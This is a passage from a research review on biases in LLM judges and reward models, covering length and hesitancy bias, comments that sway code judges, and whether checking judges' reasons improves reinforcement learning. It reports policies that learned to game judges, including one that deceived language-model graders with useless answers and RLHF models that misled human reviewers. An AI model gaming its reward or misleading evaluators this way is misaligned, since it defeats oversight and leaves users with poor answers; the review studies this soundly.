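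All five reward models tested were sensitive to length, but in different directions. An older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length but often chose the correct answer when it was long, so it was evidently rewarding length. The four newer models were three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Several of these sometimes rejected a long correct answer in favour of a shorter wrong one, even though they preferred the short correct answer to the same wrong one, so presentation outweighed an error.

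The newer models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can create the opposite bias. Counterfactual pairs can overcorrect in the same way. One weakness of the experiment is that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the long versions, and any mistakes it added would also have lowered their scores.

Hesitant wording had a similar effect. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% over four sets of questions, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Hesitation is informative, so a small penalty for a hesitant correct answer is reasonable, but it should not be large enough to rank that answer below a wrong one.

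Fein and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. For each answer, a reward model computes a list of numbers, h, just before it produces the score. The researchers average h over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from every answer:

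new h = h − (p · h) p

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h is 2 and the new h is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. In the two-weight model, the repair would mean setting b to zero and leaving a unchanged. It reduced the effects of length and hesitation without significantly reducing accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well for sycophancy and for preferences for particular models' writing styles, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

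### Changing the surface of a program

Code suits such tests because a researcher can change a program's names and comments without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all existing comments, then made several altered versions of every program. The judges assessed one program at a time, reasoning about it before labelling it correct or incorrect.

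The table shows results for Python. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on correct programs and the second is accuracy on incorrect ones.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 |
| A comment that vouches for the code | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 |
| Meaningless variable names | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 |
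| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 |

A comment vouching for the code made all three judges more likely to accept a program, whether or not it was correct. GPT-4o accepted more of the correct programs but rejected fewer of the incorrect ones, so its average accuracy over both kinds fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown most of the change. The effect matters more when a judge compares two programs, because the comment might appear only on the worse one.

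GPT-4o's judgments of incorrect programs are also evidence that presentation can outweigh an error. It rejected 63.1% of the programs when they had no comments but only 51.0% when they were labelled correct in a comment. The comment therefore reversed a correct rejection for at least 12% of the programs. These reversals probably occurred mostly where the judge was unsure, since a comment should have little effect once the judge has traced a program to a wrong output.

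Meaningless names raised acceptance in most cases even though they make a program harder to read, so the judges weren't simply rewarding tidy code. Such names may make the code look sophisticated. Comments that misdescribe the task had the largest effect, and made judges reject many correct programs. A reviewer could fairly object to a misleading comment, but it doesn't make the program give wrong results. Moon and colleagues found that the biases persisted when judges had to write test cases before giving a verdict, perhaps because the judges couldn't run the tests.

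Text outside the programs can have similar effects. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left both programs unchanged and varied only the instructions around them, for example by adding irrelevant remarks or naming the models that wrote the code. The judges' accuracy rose when the added text favoured the correct program and fell sharply when it favoured the other one. In one test, irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.5% to 62.5%. The wrong program was no better presented than the correct one, so the result shows that judges are easily distracted but doesn't show that they overvalue neat code.

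The judges in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models miss far fewer bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and MiMo V2.6. On average, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. When they correctly rejected a program, their explanation identified the actual bug 99.5% of the time, according to other models that checked the explanations.

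If a judge finds nearly every bug, presentation can rarely decide its verdict. But Farrag didn't vary the presentation, and the programs were simpler than contest solutions, so a direct comparison with GPT-4o's 63.1% would exaggerate the progress. The experiment also shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on correct labels. For one of the benchmarks, the published checking code defined its tests without running them. Even after an audit of the labels, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed. A benchmark that labels such programs correct counts a judge's rejection of them as a mistake.

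### Showing the judge what the program does

A program's output gives a judge evidence that doesn't depend on how the code looks. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a website where people ask for a program, run the versions from two anonymous models, and vote for one. They had 15 language models predict about 4,700 of these votes, with and without the output, which could be text or a screenshot. The possible verdicts were a win for either program or a tie. The table shows accuracy on all tasks and on problem solving, the category closest to ordinary programming exercises.

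| Judge | All tasks, code only (%) | All tasks, with output (%) | Problem solving, code only (%) | Problem solving, with output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges did better when given the output. The exceptions were InternVL3-78B and a smaller model from the same series. With the output, both did much worse on web pages and games but better on problem solving, so the screenshots may have been the difficulty.

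The labels in this benchmark are votes, so they don't show which program was correct. Many of the tasks are web pages and games, where appearance is part of the request, and a screenshot helps a judge predict which design people liked. Zhuo and colleagues found that showing judges the output helped most on diagrams, where it added 10.2 points on average over the 15 judges, compared with 6.5 in problem solving, 2.9 on games and 0.9 in web design. A diagram is hard to picture from its code, so it makes sense that seeing it helped. The gain in problem solving is more relevant to correctness. For the list function, a judge that sees the whole list returned for n = 0 doesn't have to work out what `xs[-0:]` means, and a documentation string is less likely to mislead it.

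### People are susceptible too

Judges learn many of their preferences from human labels, so they can also learn people's bias toward presentation. Tan and colleagues argue that people can fairly easily judge style and whether an answer follows instructions, but that on a difficult problem they may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study that Lukassen and colleagues cite, found that rich formatting and invented references swayed both people and language models.

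The best-known study of people misled about code is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). People with limited time judged whether a model's programs were correct, both before and after the model was trained by reinforcement learning to win human approval. They accepted incorrect programs from the trained model 18.3 percentage points more often, although training had not made it better at the task. The experiment shows that training on human approval can make errors harder for people to find. It doesn't show that people are misled by attractive layout, because the trained model's code was less readable.

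Running the code should help keep people from being misled by presentation, as it does for judges. Zhuo and colleagues built their website around running the code because, in earlier research they cite, people often misjudged programs they had only read.

Some surface cues may affect people less. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with some faults inserted. Some reviewers saw part of the code labelled as AI-generated. As the title indicates, people spent more time on labelled code but examined it in much the same way.

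### When presentation is a legitimate merit

Defenders of judges can reply that good presentation is worth rewarding, because readable code is easier to maintain and a proof with clear steps is easier to check. If two list functions both work for every allowed n, a judge that prefers the one with a descriptive name and a documentation string isn't making a mistake. By this standard, Soumik's formatting test is too strict in expecting a tie, and a judge is at fault when it prefers formatting much more often than people do.

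Tan and colleagues propose that a judge first consider whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. Under this order, style can break a tie but can never make up for an error. A reward model that adds up points may violate this order even if each presentation feature has a small weight. If correctness is worth 2 points and headings, comments, descriptive names and numbered steps are worth 0.6 each, a wrong answer with all four gets 2.4 points and beats a correct answer with none.

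Programmers can disagree widely about which presentation is better. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 programmers compare about 3,000 pairs of working Python programs. The programs in each pair differed in number of comments, division into functions, efficiency or readability. Three programmers rated each pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other. On pairs that differed in comments, two programmers' ratings were 1.93 points apart on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if they had rated at random. On pairs that differed in readability, the average gap was smaller, at 1.49. A judge that always rewards more comments therefore doesn't reflect a preference that programmers share.

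Language models were also inconsistent about which code they preferred. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between kinds of code, first from a description and then from the programs themselves. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model might favour extensive comments when given the description, then pick the program with few. The researchers also looked closely at 20 cases where GPT-5 mini disagreed with the programmers over efficiency, and found that the model sometimes chose the less efficient program because it looked simpler.

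One way to reward presentation without letting it hide errors is to score correctness and presentation separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an earlier model from Nvidia, gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. But when Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for RM-Bench, those for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, so a separate correctness score is of little use if the model can't find the error. *Themis* reports that existing reward models were also poor at judging other qualities of code, and often no better than random on efficiency and security. With a model trained on pairs sorted by criterion, as the project's own models are, a developer could compare programs on correctness first and use the readability score only when both appear to work.

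## Whether a right verdict for a wrong reason does harm

A judge that favours headings and numbered steps still reaches the right verdict whenever the better answer happens to have them, and the poor reason does no harm on that pair. Critics of verdict-only training expect the harm to come later, when a policy trains against the judge and writes answers unlike those in the data.

### How a shortcut could do harm

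Verdict accuracy doesn't distinguish between judges that are right equally often for different reasons. Suppose one judge checks the arithmetic and makes random mistakes in 10% of test pairs. Another always chooses the answer with numbered steps, which happens to be the correct one in 90% of the pairs, so both judges have the same verdict accuracy.

A policy that trains against the first judge gets more reward for correct answers, whatever their layout, and the random errors largely cancel out. Against the second judge, the policy gains only by numbering its steps, so it will soon number them in every answer, whether the result is 47 or 53. Numbered steps then no longer distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and the second judge's accuracy on the policy's answers falls from 90% to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed.

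This argument concerns what actually caused the verdict, which may differ from the reason the judge writes down. A judge could notice the double counting but write about the headings, or choose by the headings and then cite the double counting. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same two summaries with different labels, such as true or false statements about which one a language model had written. The judges' explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. A wrong written reason is therefore only indirect evidence of a weakness that a policy could exploit.

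### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* provides the best-known evidence of actual harm. It compares two judges. RRM-32B, from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), was trained on about 420,000 pairs with a reward that depended only on its verdict. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge. The table shows their results on three sets of pairs, including PPE Preference, a collection of human preferences.

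| Pairs | Verdict accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Verdict accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B (%) | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Each judge then supervised the training of a policy that started from Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and that answer wasn't much longer than the other, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily under both judges. However, the policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

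*R-Align* attributes the collapse to shallow cues that RRM-32B rewarded and the policy learned to exploit, but the judges' different starting models could explain some or all of it. RRM-32B started from an older Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own reasoning model, while Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model did well on RewardBench 2.

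RRM-32B is also a strong judge of mathematics. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, it chose the correct answer in 94.3% of pairs from the MATH problems. When picking one of 32 candidate solutions, it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning with a judge from this series as the reward model also improved a policy's score on GPQA's science questions. Verdict-only training therefore doesn't always produce a judge that ruins the policy trained with it, whatever went wrong in the later experiment.

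### Checking the reasons

*R-Align* measures spurious correctness against reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the annotators' reviews and, where they disagreed, used the review that pointed out an objective error. Otherwise, it had to justify a known label, putting accuracy first. If it found no material difference between the answers, it had to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label.

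For the published measurements, Gemini 3 Pro also checked the judges' rationales against these explanations. During training, where every judgement needs a check, a cheaper open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the checking instead.

Training gives full reward if the verdict is right and its rationale passes the check, and none otherwise. The table compares results on HelpSteer3 under this reward and under one based only on the verdict. The last column is the fidelity score, *R-Align*'s term for the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason were right. It equals verdict accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness.

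| Judge | Verdict accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Fidelity score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons checked | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasons checked | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Training on verdicts alone made the larger judge more accurate but made its reasons worse. It hardly changed the smaller judge on these pairs. Chen and colleagues found a bigger effect in the RIGHTDIFF experiments, where spurious correctness doubled while accuracy rose by less than a point.

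### What happened to the policies

Each of these six judges was used to train a policy from the same starting point, on prompts from a website where people compare chatbots. AIME is an American mathematics competition, IFBench tests instruction following, and MultiChallenge tests long conversations.

| Test | Before training | 8B judge, untrained | 8B, verdict-only | 8B, reasons checked | 14B judge, untrained | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, reasons checked |
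|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
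| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Checking the reasons raised the average from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller judge and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger one. About half of the smaller judge's gain and two thirds of the larger one's came from WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, three tests that language models grade.

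The first five tests have answers that a program can check, and training mostly lowered scores on them. Only one of the ten results from the two judges with checked reasons, the 51.5 on LiveCodeBench, is above the starting score. In mathematics and code, it is therefore more useful to compare the judges by how much ability each preserved.

The strongest evidence for checking reasons comes from the smaller judge. The policy trained with it fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on AIME 2025 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone, but only to 64.2 when its reasons were also checked. But an untrained Qwen3-8B judge did just as well, at 64.8, so checking the reasons only prevented a loss. The 5.9-point difference also equals fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems, though the scores evidently average several attempts. In code, the policy improved from 47.4 to 51.5 with the smaller judge and fell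 from 50.1 to 49.4 with the larger one.

The table also contains evidence against the proposed cause. Verdict-only training raised the larger judge's spurious correctness by seven points, yet the policy trained with it did about as well as the untrained judge's policy, on average and in mathematics. The smaller judge's spurious correctness barely changed, but its policy lost 6.5 points on AIME 2025. If poor reasons had caused the damage, the larger judge's policy should have lost more points.

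### A correlation from seven policies

*R-Align* reports that, across its policies, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlates with the policy's average at 0.95, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy. The other two sets of pairs gave similar results. These correlations are the main statistical support for the claim that reasons matter more than verdicts.

The figures seem to come from only seven policies, the six in the table and the one trained against RRM-32B. They fit if that last policy averaged about 55. That would be slightly above the starting score of 53.9, so the collapse may have erased the policy's gains without making it worse than before training. With seven points, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

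The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had good verdict accuracy but produced a poor policy. Without it, the correlation for verdict accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, and the one for the fidelity score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If the average covers only the mathematics and code benchmarks (the two AIME competitions and LiveCodeBench), both correlations for the remaining six policies are about 0.48, so the fidelity score predicted policy quality there no better than verdict accuracy did.

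A weak link between accuracy and policy quality wouldn't show that reasons are the missing factor. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier findings that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce stronger policies. Malik and colleagues trained policies against reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 and got similar results, as long as the reward model suited the policy.

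### One model as author and examiner

Gemini 3 Pro checked rationales against its own explanations, so a judge that gives rationales like Gemini's will look sounder than one that reaches the same verdict by another valid route. Gemini's own results as a judge suggest that this affects the scores. On PPE Preference, its spurious correctness was only 1.6%, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both in their reasoning modes, even though its verdicts were less accurate than theirs. The simplest explanation is that Gemini's rationales tend to match the explanations it wrote itself.

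To test Gemini's checking, people also compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with the reference explanations. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 of 0.90). If 60% of the rationales deserved to pass, a checker that passed them all would score 0.75. But the people assumed that Gemini's reference explanations were right, so the test shows only that Gemini can match a rationale to an explanation. The 53 pairs also came from HelpSteer3, where Gemini's explanations were based on human reviews. For most of the mathematics and code in the training data, Gemini had only the label to work from.

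The finding that reasons get worse under verdict-only training doesn't depend on Gemini. Wang and colleagues found the same decline in Rationale Consistency, a measure based on human justifications. They used one model to split the justifications into points, another to reward the judge and a third to evaluate it. The further claim that worse reasons lead to worse policies needs independent confirmation.

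### Other experiments with policies

Wang and colleagues also took that step, with a 30-billion-parameter policy. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 19.1 with the verdict-only judge and 21.2 with the judge that had also learned from human reasons, but the margins of error overlap. On creative writing, the gap was clear, with scores of 62.0 and 69.1 respectively. This supports *R-Align*'s results for general requests, but the experiment did not test mathematics or code separately, and a language model did the scoring.

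*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model report from the company behind *R-Align*, describes a similar check on a judge's reasoning. The check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The report doesn't break the gains down by subject, and it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same company.

Scores from language models are weak evidence here, as an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) shows. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they treated one strong model as the standard of correct judgement and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Two judges with 4 billion parameters reached almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The first had learned to imitate the strong model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the second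 had learned only from its scores. Policies trained against the first judge earned high marks from the strong model, while those trained against the second earned high marks only from that judge.

This result supports teaching judges the right reasons less strongly than it first appears. When Liu and colleagues read the answers from a high-scoring policy, they found that it had learned to deceive language models into giving good marks. Its answers were often useless to the person asking, yet they also scored well on Arena-Hard, where a different model does the scoring. An 8-billion-parameter policy beat a Gemini model in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons. The first judge may have copied the strong model's blind spots along with its reasoning, so the same answers fooled both.

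The same experiment casts doubt on written criteria as a substitute. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave scores without reasoning first. Rubrics from the strong model raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies trained against it still learned to exploit it.

### Wrong reasons in mathematics

A wrong reason can do more direct harm when a judge assesses a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that scores proofs and lists their errors. During training on flawed proofs, the verifier could earn full reward for predicting the right score even if it invented the errors. A policy that used such a list to revise its proof would change sound steps and leave the real gap in place. To fix this, DeepSeek added a second model that checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the score, and used its feedback to train the verifier.

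*FAPO* (2025) examines a related problem in policies, which can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, such as miscounts that cancel out. Rewarding flawed solutions sped up the policy's progress early in training, when it could rarely produce a fully correct one, but may have held it back later by reinforcing unreliable methods. The paper's method therefore penalises flawed solutions, and the emphasis shifts towards sound ones as the policy improves. No experiment has tested whether the same happens with judges, but if they learn in a similar way, rewarding only the verdict might be reasonable at first and become harmful only with long training.

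### An experiment for mathematics and code

To settle the matter, researchers would need judges that differ in their reasons and as little as possible in anything else. They could train several copies of one model with a verdict-only reward and several with the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward is given less often, which may itself affect training. To control for this, a third group would be denied the reward for correct verdicts at random, as often as the checking model withholds it in the all-or-nothing group. The researchers would then choose judges with equal verdict accuracy from all three groups.

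The reference explanations should not depend on a language model's guess. They could come from failed tests for code and from planted mistakes for mathematics. Proofs need experts' notes, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows how to use them. Experts mark the first fatal error in a proof. A checking model then compares the errors the verifier reports with the experts' marks, under instructions not to regrade the proof. Reporting errors in later steps doesn't count against the verifier. The paper uses this comparison to evaluate verifiers and to reward them in training.

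The researchers would use each judge to train several policies, from at least two model families, so that a mismatch between judge and policy can't explain the result. They would grade the policies with answer keys and hidden tests on several hundred problems, including edge cases such as n = 0 for the list function. They would periodically measure the judge's accuracy on the policy's newest answers and count the headings and comments in them.

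If wrong reasons do harm, the verdict-only judges should become less accurate as their policies change, and those policies should add more decoration and solve fewer problems than the second group's policies. If the third group does as well as the second, the benefit comes from the scarcer reward. If all three groups solve equally many problems, developers who have accurate verdicts in mathematics and code don't need to pay for explanations to prevent this harm.
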